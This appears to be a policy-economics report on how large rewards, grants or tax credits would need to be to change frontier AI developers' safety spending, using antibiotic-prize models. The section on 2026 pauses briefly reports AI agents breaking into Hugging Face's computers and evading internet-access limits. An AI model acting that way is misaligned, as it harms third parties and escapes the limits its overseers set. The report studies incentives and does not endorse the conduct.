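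There appears to be no reliable public figure for what any frontier AI developer spends on safety. Such a figure would be hard to produce because much of the work serves two purposes, and safety experiments can run on the same computers as ordinary training. For example, testing whether Claude follows instructions reduces the risk of harm and also improves Claude as a product.

Much more is known about Anthropic's total income and costs. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports revenue of $17.0 billion and an operating loss of $567 million for July to September 2026. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Narrows Revenue Gap With OpenAI Ahead of Its IPO* gives an operating profit of 11% of revenue, but this adjusted figure leaves out some costs. In the first half of the year, computing and infrastructure cost $8.9 billion, according to Financial Express'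 *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses*. A $100 million safety project would have added about 1% to that amount.

Unlike Achaogen and Melinta, the antibiotic makers that went bankrupt, Anthropic does not need a reward to finance such a project. It held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June. According to Prothom Alo's *Anthropic valued at $1.5 trillion as IPO raises record $81 billion*, its November share sales totaled $107.3 billion, including a private sale to business partners, and most of that money went to the company. A reward for a large AI developer therefore only has to make the work worth choosing. Much of Anthropic's cash already has a purpose, however. The company has promised to spend $900.9 billion on purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, with $70.7 billion due within a year.

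Mowshowitz, a writer who follows the industry closely, thinks Anthropic's share prospectus understates the company's willingness to bear real costs for safety. A company has reasons to stress profit when it is selling shares, so the prospectus is poor evidence of how much Anthropic would give up in practice.

Anthropic's latest run-rate revenue was $81 billion a year at the end of October. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) explains that the company takes 28 days of usage charges and one month of subscriptions and scales both up to a year. No outsider has verified the result. OpenAI's run rate is less certain. PYMNTS puts it near $50 billion, but Axios reported nearly $70 billion in September (*OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B*).

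### How competition changes the reward

Most antibiotic estimates calculate the reward that one typical project needs. A funder of AI safety might instead want a reward large enough to give, for example, a 70% chance that at least one developer succeeds. *A methodology to estimate the size of an advance market commitment* (Arnesen, 2025) provides formulas for calculating this. An advance market commitment is a promise to subsidise each unit sold of a product that doesn't exist yet, but the formulas work for any payment on success.

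In a hypothetical case, each attempt to develop a safety measure costs $100 million and has a 10% chance of success. Dividing the cost by the chance of success gives a reward of $1.0 billion, which is enough to make one attempt worthwhile. If a second company entered, the two might have to share the reward, so neither could expect to cover its costs. A $1.0 billion reward would therefore attract only one attempt, giving the funder a 10% chance of getting the safety measure.

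If c is the cost of an attempt, p its chance of success and θ the funder's target, the number of independent attempts needed is:

n = ln(1 − θ) / ln(1 − p)

For a 70% target this gives 11.4 attempts. (The formula allows fractions, but in practice the funder would need 12.) Arnesen first assumes that a different firm makes each attempt and that all the winners split the reward equally. Each firm can then expect to receive a fraction θ/n of it, which has to cover its cost:

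X = n × c / θ

X is the reward, valued on the day the firms start work. In the invented case it comes to $1.6 billion. The extra $0.6 billion compensates the firms for the chance of having to share the reward.

The answer is much larger if one firm makes all the attempts. That firm gains nothing from a second success, so the last attempt pays off only if it succeeds and all the others fail. The reward has to be large enough to justify that last attempt:

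X = c × (1 − p) / [p × (1 − θ)]

The last attempt has only a 3.3% chance of changing the outcome, so the reward has to be $3.0 billion. If the funder offered the single firm $1.6 billion instead, the firm would stop after five attempts, and the chance of success would be 41%.

Real markets usually lie between these two cases. Arnesen assumes that a fixed number of identical firms divide the attempts equally, and calculates the reward by computer. The second column of the table shows the results of his method for the invented case. The third column covers failures that firms share.

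| Competing developers | Reward if attempts are independent | Reward if there is a 20% chance that the goal is impossible |
|---|---|---|
| One | $3.0bn | $7.0bn |
| Two | $2.1bn | $3.7bn |
| Four | $1.8bn | $2.7bn |
| One for each attempt | $1.6bn | $2.2bn |

Adding a second developer saves more than adding any later one. The number of developers that can compete depends on the goal. Dozens of hardware companies might try to build a device for data centres, but only Anthropic can build a safety measure into Claude's training. So a reward for changing a particular company's models is close to the single-developer case, even when several companies train similar models.

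These calculations assume that all the attempts run at the same time. If a single firm made them one after another and stopped at the first success, each attempt would have a 10% chance of winning the whole reward, and $1.0 billion would be just enough. Arnesen mentions this option but does not model it. But at six months per attempt, a funder might have to wait six years for the same 70% chance of success, and by then the measure might have to work on very different models.

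### When attempts fail together

Twelve attempts are less useful if they are all likely to fail for the same reason. Arnesen allows for two such reasons. Every firm fails if the goal is impossible with current science, and all of one firm's attempts fail if its approach is unsound.

The third column of the table covers the first possibility. It assumes an 80% chance that the goal is possible and, if it is, a 12.5% chance that each attempt succeeds, so the overall chance per attempt is still 10%. To reach 70% overall, the firms need an 87.5% chance of success if the goal is possible. That takes 15.6 attempts instead of 11.4. The later attempts are also more likely to duplicate an earlier success, so the reward for a single firm more than doubles, to $7.0 billion.

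If a goal has only a 60% chance of being possible, no reward can raise the chance of success above 60%. This limit could well apply to a grand prize for solving alignment. For narrower goals, AI developers may still fail together more often than drug companies do, because they train similar models with similar methods. Arnesen recommends letting competitors reach the goal in different ways, which makes it less likely that they all fail. For AI, that would mean paying for a result, such as a lower rate of harmful actions in a test, and letting developers choose the technique.

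### The methane vaccine and the sizing tool

Arnesen applies the full model to a vaccine that would make cattle give off less methane, a greenhouse gas. Ranchers gain nothing from the vaccine, so they wouldn't pay for it. His cost and success figures come from a 2014 study of a poultry vaccine. A complete attempt costs about $3.4 million, but most attempts stop early, so the expected cost is $1.8 million. The chance of success is 2.7%. He estimated the other inputs himself, partly from interviews with experts. He assumes that six firms could compete, that there is a 75% chance the vaccine is possible, and that if it is, each firm's approach has a two-thirds chance of being sound.

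He finds that the funder should commit $702 million in today's money for a two-thirds chance of at least one vaccine, though one table in the paper gives the target as 70%. His equations imply that the six firms would make nearly 70 attempts in total, and that the payment would be worth roughly $240 million to them on the day they start. About $150 million of the rest pays for producing the vaccine. Most of the remaining $300 million or so compensates the firms for waiting, since the subsidies arrive 9 to 18 years after the start and firms discount them at 8% a year, while the funder uses 2%.

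The result depends heavily on inputs that nobody can observe, such as the number of firms. The commitment rises to $1.28 billion with three firms instead of six, and falls to $620 million with nine. The number of firms matters less when the target chance of success is lower. At a target of 50%, going from six firms to three raises the commitment by only 19%. If an AI safety reward has few possible competitors, its funder could therefore save a lot by accepting a lower chance of success.

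A subsidy per unit can also end up partly with buyers, because if two firms succeed, they compete by cutting prices. Arnesen thinks adding 10–20% to the commitment would be a rough but reasonable allowance for this. An AI safety reward could avoid the problem by being a lump sum.

The sizing tool from the Market Shaping Accelerator, a programme at the Center for Global Development, uses similar reasoning. The user enters the target chance of success, the chance that one attempt succeeds and the expected cost of an attempt. The tool gives the reward and the number of attempts that reward should attract. The Center calls the tool an order-of-magnitude calculator.

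The Center illustrates the tool with the methane vaccine, assuming that each attempt costs $1.8 million and has a 3% chance of success, and aiming for a 70% chance that at least one succeeds. With those inputs, Arnesen's formula for many independent firms gives about $100 million. The Center's published total of $702 million matches his full model, which also includes shared failures, the small number of firms, production costs and the long wait. The tool has no input for the number of firms, so its estimate might be about half the reward needed for a measure that only one AI developer could build.

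The vaccine is also an easier case than most AI safety measures because Arnesen can estimate how much success would be worth. US government estimates of the damage from methane imply that each vaccination would be worth about $64 to society, and he estimates that total benefits would be more than 12 times the costs. Nobody has a comparable figure for a safety measure that lowers the chance of a serious AI accident by an unknown amount.

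### Whether grants would be cheaper

A funder could instead pay for the attempts directly. In the invented case, grants for 11.4 attempts would cost $1.14 billion whether or not any succeeded. The $1.6 billion reward for many competing firms would also cost $1.14 billion on average, because the funder would pay it only 70% of the time. With a single firm, the average payment would be $2.1 billion, nearly twice the cost of the work.

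Arnesen's comparison makes rewards look worse than this. He writes that, for attempts with a 5% chance of success, grants would cost 23.5 times as much as one attempt and a reward would have to be 56 times as much. But his formula for many firms gives 33.5 times for a 5% chance. It gives 56 for a 3% chance, where grants would cost 39.5 times as much as one attempt. He also compares the reward a funder would have to promise with what it would spend on grants, although it pays no reward if every attempt fails. He is right that waiting raises the cost, and he estimates that a reward can end up three to four times as expensive as grants.

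Firms may know their own costs and chances of success better than a funder does. *Push and Pull Funding for Social Innovation*, a preliminary draft by Sayed and Snyder (2026), studies this situation. A grant attracts any firm with low enough costs, including firms that are unlikely to succeed, while a reward attracts firms that have low enough costs and also expect to succeed. Sayed and Snyder find that the cheapest scheme almost always includes some reward, often combined with grants. If the funder must choose one, grants are cheaper when there are few firms or the target is high.

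There are few frontier AI developers, so this result supports using grants for measures that only they can build. But Sayed and Snyder assume that firms earn nothing from the work unless the funder pays them, and that firms given a grant will attempt the work. A developer with more than $100 billion in cash might accept a grant for a project it had already planned. Grants make more sense for small outside teams, which may not be able to fund years of research in the hope of winning a prize.

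### The cost of delaying a release

Safety work on an AI model can delay the company's main product, whereas an antibiotic project rarely stops a company from selling its other drugs. The income lost to the delay may be far larger than the cost of the safety work.

The numbers in this example are invented, apart from the revenue. A safety measure costs Anthropic $200 million, delays the release of a new model by four weeks and has a 50% chance of being certified. The break-even reward is the cost plus the lost revenue, divided by the chance of certification. At a run rate of $81 billion, four weeks of revenue come to $6.2 billion. The break-even reward is $1.6 billion if the delay loses 10% of that revenue, and $6.6 billion if it loses 50%.

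| Revenue lost over the four weeks | Delay happens whatever the result | Delay happens only if the measure passes | Delay happens whatever the result, but computing costs fall with revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0.4bn | $0.4bn | $0.4bn |
| 10% | $1.6bn | $1.0bn | $0.9bn |
| 50% | $6.6bn | $3.5bn | $3.0bn |

The third column shows why early testing matters. If evaluators can test the measure before the company postpones anything, the company risks only the $200 million on a measure that may fail. A funder could therefore save more by arranging early tests than by finding a cheaper measure.

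The last column converts lost revenue into lost profit. PYMNTS reports that Anthropic earned $1.70 of revenue for each dollar it spent on computing in the third quarter. If the company could avoid the computing cost of every lost sale, each dollar of lost revenue would reduce profit by 41 cents. It probably can't, because some of its contracts require it to pay for a minimum amount of computing. But it might use the idle computers for training or research, so the true loss probably lies between the second and fourth columns.

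A loss of 50% looks too high for a short delay, since the company would keep selling its existing models. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's models were weak compared with its rivals' in the third quarter of 2026, yet revenue still rose 47% from the previous quarter. But the effects of a delay could last longer than four weeks. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Run-Rate Revenue Jumps $10B To $81B* reports that the run rate grew by $10 billion in October. If a delay put the whole business one month behind and growth continued at that pace, Anthropic would take in about $10 billion less over the following year.

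Fast growth also makes any fixed reward outdated. Reuters reported in August that Anthropic's run rate had passed $65 billion by the end of July. With that figure, the two rewards would be $1.4 billion and $5.4 billion, so three months of growth added $1.2 billion to the larger one. A funder could promise a percentage of revenue instead, but then it would not know how much money to set aside.

The loss also depends on what competitors do, because customers have less reason to leave if every developer is late. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called in September for AI companies to improve their models more slowly. By Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic won't slow down unless the rest of the industry does too. Paying several developers to wait together might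 therefore cost less per company than paying one to wait alone.

### What developers gave up in 2026 without a reward

Both companies held back some work in 2026 without being paid to. In July, during a security test, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) broke into the computers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* that its largest planned training run of this kind stayed on hold until 28 August. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

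OpenAI stopped training its most capable models again in September, after another agent got around limits on its internet access. Later that month, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that the company had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what its users had authorised.

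The shelved release is the closest real case to the hypothetical delay. With annualized revenue of $50 billion to $70 billion, losing 10% of four weeks' revenue would cost OpenAI about $400 million to $500 million. But nobody outside the company knows how much revenue it expected from the new model, how long the delay would last or what it did with the computers in the meantime.

When a company pauses, that shows only that it expected continuing to cost more than stopping. After the Hugging Face break-in, continuing could have meant lawsuits, new regulation, lost customers and another attack. Those risks may have been large enough to justify an expensive pause, or the pause may have cost very little. The same company might refuse a much cheaper measure if no recent accident had made the danger obvious. The pauses are therefore weak evidence of how much a developer would have to be paid to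 agree to safety work it didn't already want to do.

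## Finding out what payment would change AI developers' safety spending

An antibiotic reward usually pays for a project that would not otherwise exist. Frontier AI developers already do some safety work, so a funder could pay for results the developers had planned to produce anyway. The funder has to consider additionality, the part of an outcome that would not have happened without the payment.

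Suppose a developer is considering ten safety projects and would complete six of them without a reward. A funder offers $20 million for each completed project, which makes two more worth doing. The funder pays $160 million for eight projects, but only two are additional, so each additional project costs $80 million, four times the advertised reward. In DRIVE-AB's simulation, only four of the 18 rewarded antibiotics would have been developed anyway, so paying for them raised the cost per additional drug by less than a third.

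The funder could pay only for work beyond a baseline, but the baseline is hard to set. Arbel (2026), in *Catalytic Regulation*, writes that OpenAI promised its safety team 20% of the computing power it had secured and later gave the team 1% to 2%. If the funder used the promised 20% as the baseline, OpenAI would earn nothing until it had raised the team's share at least tenfold, but if the funder used the actual share, it would be paying for computing power that OpenAI had already promised.

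### Asking developers for their price

In December 2024, the German economic research institute ZEW published a plan for finding the right payment by asking developers. In *Safe AI Made in the EU*, Rehse, Valet and Walter (2024) propose that the European Union set a series of safety milestones. The first developer to reach a milestone would receive a fixed reward, and the others could compete for the next one. Companies, universities and other institutions could take part, though the EU might require them to be based in Europe or to publish their models.

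The plan draws on how AI companies raised money for larger models. Performance improved fairly predictably as the companies used more data and larger models, so investors could see what another billion dollars might achieve. Rehse and colleagues hope that milestone payments would lead developers to a similarly predictable way of improving safety. They name no sum for any milestone. The EU would work it out in four steps:

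1. The EU announces that it intends to commit substantial funding.
2. Developers register in advance, and only those that register can win the next reward.
3. The EU asks a random sample of them for the smallest reward that would lead them to try to reach the milestone first.
4. It sets the reward according to the answers and its budget. A higher reward attracts more developers.

Developers have an obvious reason to name a high figure in the third step. To discourage this, the EU would also ask each developer what it would pay for graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips used to train AI models. It would then offer the developer GPUs at the price named by another respondent that had asked for a similar reward. Rehse and colleagues expect developers that need large rewards to value GPUs more, because their plans use more computing power. A developer that exaggerates would therefore be offered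 GPUs at an unattractively high price.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that developers who need a $100 million payment value a batch of GPUs at $20 million, those who need $200 million value it at $25 million, and those who need $300 million value it at $30 million. A developer that needs $200 million but claims to need $300 million has to pay $30 million for GPUs worth $25 million to it. It loses $5 million on the purchase, but only if the EU can make it buy the GPUs. Rehse and colleagues would ideally require the purchase.

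They write that the opposite holds for a developer that understates its needs, but this means the developer gets a bargain instead of an overpriced batch. If the same developer claims to need only $100 million, it gets the GPUs for $20 million and gains $5 million. The GPU offer therefore encourages developers to understate their needs, while the hope of a larger reward encourages them to exaggerate. If exaggerating would raise the reward by $20 million and the developer has a 25% chance of winning it, the expected gain is $5 million and the two effects cancel. Unless they cancel, the developer has a reason to lie in one direction or the other.

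A choice between two goods of equal price, such as GPUs and a set of training data, might work better. A developer matched with companies unlike itself would then get the good it wanted less, whichever way it had lied. This still works only if the reward a developer needs is related to which good it prefers. For the largest companies, that may not be true of GPUs. Anthropic has committed to spending so much on computing that a discount on a few thousand chips would hardly affect its answer.

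Rehse and colleagues acknowledge that developers might misunderstand the survey or collude to push up the rewards, and they suggest careful design as the remedy. Both problems should be manageable with hundreds of respondents. But there are only a few frontier AI developers, which careful design can't change, so each answer could change the reward a lot, and two or three companies could agree on a figure in advance.

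The answers also depend on how many competitors each developer expects, and a larger reward would attract more competitors. The EU would have to tell respondents how many to assume, or ask separately for their costs and their chances of success.

### What a milestone would measure

Rehse and colleagues warn that developers may train a model to pass a safety test without making it safer. If the test checks for forbidden words, for example, a model can avoid those words and still give dangerous answers. They would instead pay people to try to make the model misbehave, and have others check the results. They would also require the model to perform well in general, since a model that never answers would be safe but useless. To measure general performance, they suggest Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. They consider it difficult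 to game, but this seems too confident, because a developer could train its model to write in the style that voters prefer.

Their example of a safety milestone is a model that makes fewer factual errors when users ask for accuracy. Developers already have a commercial reason to reduce these errors, since customers want correct answers. The next model might reach the milestone without extra safety work, and the EU would pay for progress that would have happened anyway. Arbel points to a wider problem of this kind, citing studies in which scores on many safety tests rose with models' general abilities.

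A funder could reduce this risk by forecasting how ordinary progress will affect the score and paying only for improvement beyond the forecast. It could also choose goals with little commercial value. Rehse and colleagues advise setting rewards on the high side when in doubt, because safe AI would be so valuable. A high reward makes sense for a goal developers would otherwise neglect, but for factual accuracy it could mostly mean paying more for work they had already planned.

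### Estimating how strongly spending responds

A funder can also size a payment by how strongly developers respond to a lower cost. The usual measure is an elasticity, which is roughly the percentage by which spending rises when its cost to the company falls by 1%. If the elasticity is e and a subsidy pays a share s of all safety spending, then:

new spending = old spending × (1 − s)⁻ᵉ

The table shows what it would cost to double a safety budget of $100 million.

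| Elasticity | Share the funder pays | Cost to the funder | Developer's own spending afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 29% | $59m | $141m |
| 1 | 50% | $100m | $100m |
| 0.5 | 75% | $150m | $50m |

In every row, the public gets an extra $100 million of safety work. With an elasticity of 2, the developer adds $41 million of its own money. With an elasticity of 0.5, it cuts its own spending in half, and public money replaces the half it cut.

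Paying only for spending above the original $100 million would halve the funder's cost in each row. But a developer that expected this could postpone safety work to lower its baseline, then collect the subsidy for catching up.

Governments subsidise ordinary research through tax credits, and economists can estimate how much spending responds to a credit by comparing spending before and after the credit changes. Arbel, a law professor at the University of Alabama, proposes a similar credit for AI safety research, modelled on the US Orphan Drug Act of 1983. The Act gave companies a tax credit for work on rare diseases, and regulators approved hundreds of drugs for those diseases in the following decades. But it also gave the drugs a period of market exclusivity, so the approvals don't show how much the credit achieved by itself.

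Arbel argues that the credit worked by changing how rich companies chose to spend money they already had. AI developers also have the money, so the comparison is fair. But he gives no elasticity for safety research, and there are several reasons not to use one estimated for research in general.

A tax credit covers the cost of staff and computers but not the cost of a delayed release. Suppose each dollar of safety spending also costs the developer four dollars in delayed income. A 50% credit then lowers the full cost by only 10%, from $5.00 to $4.50. With an elasticity of 1, the safety budget rises from $100 million to $111 million, and the funder pays $56 million for $11 million of extra work.

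A company that receives money for safety research has a reason to relabel other research as safety research. Arbel thinks elaborate schemes to do this would be irrational, because the subsidy is modest and the damage to the company's reputation could be large. But much research already serves both safety and other purposes, so a company may only need to classify a project differently. If a developer relabels $50 million of existing work, a funder offering a 50% subsidy pays an extra $25 million and gets no new safety research. Arbel and his co-author Mirit Eyal have designed audits to limit this.

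If few people can do safety research, a subsidy may raise their pay before it increases the amount of research. Recorded spending could double with hardly any change in the number of researchers.

A company that makes a loss owes little or no income tax, so a tax credit is worth less to it unless the government pays the unused part in cash. Anthropic made an operating loss in the third quarter of 2026.

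Arbel also suggests a credit for customers who buy AI services with a safety certificate, and gives 10% as an example. If all of Anthropic's sales qualified, the credit would cost $8.1 billion a year at the company's October run rate of $81 billion. An incentive of that size could influence when a company releases a model, and it would grow with the company's revenue. Its effect would depend on the certificate's standard, because if existing models already met it, the government would pay billions without changing what developers do.

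### Whether the money would reduce the danger

Higher safety spending doesn't guarantee safer AI, because a developer may use its new safety methods to move faster. Economists have studied this with models of companies racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could match people at a wide range of mental work. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) assume that each company divides limited resources between speed and safety. The first to build AGI gains a large prize, but unsafe AGI could destroy everything, including the losing companies.

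They find that giving every company more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on safety depends on the number of companies. UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three researchers work, explains that extra resources may improve safety when there are few competitors, because a company can then pursue both speed and safety. Above a critical number of companies, extra resources reduce safety. Companies then keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good, since a rival's disaster would hurt them whether they raced or not. The critical number depends on the value of winning and the danger of AGI, so a funder would find it hard to know which case applies.

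Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, study a subsidy for computing power. Each company splits its computing power between performance and safety, and higher performance can make a system harder to keep safe. They write the odds that a company avoids a disaster as:

s = A × Xₛᵅ × p⁻ᶿ, where p = B × Xₚᵝ

- Xₛ and Xₚ are the amounts of computing power used for safety and performance.
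- p is the system's performance.
- α and β measure how quickly safety and performance improve with computing power.
- θ measures how much harder safety becomes as performance rises.
- A and B are constants.

For identical companies, cheaper computing lowers safety if θ is greater than α/β. Suppose α and β are both 0.5, so α/β is 1, and a company uses four times as much computing power for each purpose. If θ is 2, the odds of avoiding a disaster fall by half, so a 90% chance of avoiding one becomes 82%. If θ is 0.5, the odds rise by 41%, so a 90% chance becomes 93%.

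Jensen and colleagues find that subsidising only one company can make the race more dangerous if the subsidy is small, but a large enough subsidy leaves rivals so far behind that the favoured company can be very safe without much risk of losing. This result assumes that the prize for winning is fixed. If better performance is valuable in itself, the favoured company has a reason to keep hurrying even without serious rivals.

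Helping the more careful company isn't always safer either. Its rival may cut corners to keep up, and the careful company's extra safety work may not make up for that. Subsidising a company that considers safety difficult is reliably better only if its rival considers safety far easier and only the winner of the race can cause a disaster. Jensen and colleagues reached these results by computing many examples, so they may have missed exceptions.

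Unlike cheap computing, a safety reward requires the developer to produce a safety result, so the models don't show that such rewards would backfire. They do give reason for caution about unrestricted grants, and about large cash prizes that the winner can spend on training its next model. Jensen and colleagues suggest studying contracts that give a company cheaper computing in return for a promised level of safety.

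Money that goes entirely to safety can still lead companies to speed up. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three companies in a scenario where unrestrained racing has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe. If every company raises safety research from 5% to 25% of its computing power, the companies respond by raising capability research from 50% to 75%. The chance of catastrophe falls to 54%, compared with 4% if they also had a common limit on speed.

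A successful reward might also make safety research more productive, for example by paying for a better method. In an illustrative scenario, Gan raises productivity by 25%. The chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63% if the companies kept the same speed, but they speed up, so it falls only to 66% and about a quarter of the benefit is lost. These percentages are not forecasts, but a funder should still expect to lose some of the benefit this way.

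*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) reaches a related conclusion by modeling two firms that can pause or race at any time. The firms may race even when safety research advances almost as fast as AI can, so a reward that speeds up safety research might not end the race. But the threat of future racing can also give firms a reason to hold back now.

Gan's model also gives a rough estimate of the cost of slowing down. If the three companies were moving at the pace that was best for them jointly, any one could raise its expected value by about 2.7% by finishing a month earlier. For a company worth $1.5 trillion, as Anthropic was when it sold shares in November, that is about $40 billion. The figure depends on Gan's assumptions about how much a head start helps, but it is several times the largest reward in the earlier example of a four-week delay. Paying only one company would also achieve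 much less than a rule for all. In Gan's model, one company slowing to the joint pace reduces the chance of catastrophe by only 27% as much as all three doing so.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment in which pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. Those who fell behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. A payment that helps the leading company pull ahead could therefore make its rival less careful. But companies have boards, lawyers and billions of dollars at stake, so they may behave differently from people playing a short game.

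### The sums in prize proposals

Few proposals for AI safety prizes estimate what the work would cost a developer. Delaney suggests "perhaps billions" for solving alignment. A reader of his essay proposes a $1 billion fund that would reward whoever did the most to make AI go well in each of ten years. Ten juries would judge each year, one after another, making 100 awards of $10 million.

| Proposal | Sum | Basis for the sum | How to decide who wins |
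|---|---|---|---|
| Grand prize for solving alignment | Perhaps billions | Rough guess | A diverse panel of safety researchers agrees that the problem is solved |
| Yearly prizes awarded in hindsight | $1 billion | 100 awards of $10 million | Juries compare contributions |
| Device that limits a data centre to running finished models | None named | – | Test a prototype against a specification |
| Contest to detect a hostile model's actions | None named | – | Measure reliability within a computing budget |
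| ZEW's milestones | None named | Survey of developers | Attempts to make the model misbehave, plus a performance test |

The largest sums are offered for the goals that are hardest to check, partly because those goals are so ambitious. A developer deciding whether to compete for billions would therefore have to guess what a future panel will think. Delaney himself doubts that one large prize at the end is the best approach, since progress is likely to come in many small steps.

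Small prizes work best when anyone can check the answer. Delaney mentions a $50,000 contest in which the trading firm Jane Street and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked people to find a hidden trigger in an AI model. Such a prize can attract students and independent researchers, but it won't change a large company's budget. Anthropic takes in about $9 million an hour at its October run rate, so a $10 million award would equal just over an hour of its revenue.

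Delaney would limit some prizes to researchers outside the frontier AI companies. These researchers are likely to care more about the money. They are also less likely to have funding for the work already, so the prizes should lead to more work that wouldn't otherwise happen. Developers would still have to adopt the result, so a funder could pay an outside team for inventing a method and then offer developers a separate payment for using it in a released model. The second payment would have to make up for any loss of speed or performance.

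Prizes can also slow research by giving teams a reason to keep their findings secret. Delaney suggests smaller payments along the way for teams that share partial results or instructive failures. These payments would help a small team pay its staff, and they would give the funder some early information about costs.

### Learning the price from small offers

Developers' decisions are better evidence of what payment they need than their survey answers. A funder could start by offering randomly chosen rewards for many small safety tasks of similar difficulty, each with a clear test. Some tasks would carry no reward, to show how much of this work developers do without payment. The table gives invented results for 40 tasks, ten at each reward level.

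| Reward per task | Tasks completed out of ten | Total paid | Cost per additional task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | – | – |
| $2 million | 4 | $8m | $8m |
| $5 million | 7 | $35m | $9m |
| $10 million | 8 | $80m | $16m |

The $5 million reward brings four additional tasks at about $9 million each. Doubling the reward adds one more task for an extra $45 million, so the funder would probably choose $5 million for the next round. The whole trial costs $123 million.

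Ten tasks per level is a small sample. If a $5 million reward had no effect, chance would still produce a gap as large as three versus seven about 9% of the time. Before committing billions, the funder could repeat the trial or use more tasks that each cost less.

Developers might also move staff from unrewarded safety tasks to rewarded ones. The reward would then appear to work even though total safety effort stayed the same. To detect this, the funder would need to know each company's total safety effort before and during the trial. The White House accord that six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026 calls for them to use external auditors, but Gan notes that it doesn't require them to publish the results. The funder could make access to each company's figures for total safety effort a condition of payment.

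Companies may also refuse low offers if they know the funder will use the trial to set a much larger reward later. Raising the offer over time makes refusal more likely. Suppose a task costs a company $30 million, and the funder offers $40 million now and $80 million in six months if nobody has completed it. Taking the first offer brings a profit of $10 million and waiting could bring $50 million, so the company waits if it sees more than a 20% chance that no rival will claim the reward first. A funder dealing with a single developer can't rely on rivals to discourage waiting, so it should make a fixed offer with a deadline and keep to it.

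In later rounds, the funder could have winners split one pot equally, which Sayed and Snyder show requires less money up front than separate prizes. If three developers each have a 50% chance of success, separate prizes of $50 million require $150 million in reserve. A shared pot of $86 million gives each developer the same expected reward. Separate prizes are better in the first trial, because each company then knows exactly what it is being offered.

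The trial would also have to move on to harder requests. The price of tasks that a spare team can finish in a month is a poor guide to the price of using scarce computing power, and a worse one to the price of postponing a release. The funder could next pay for work that uses a measured share of a company's training computers, then for a one-week delay to a release. Before hearing the offer, the company would have to give an auditor its planned release date, so that it couldn't collect money for a delay it already expected. An offer of $100 million for a week's delay is about 6% of Anthropic's weekly revenue. If every developer refused, the funder would pay nothing and could offer more to delay a later release.
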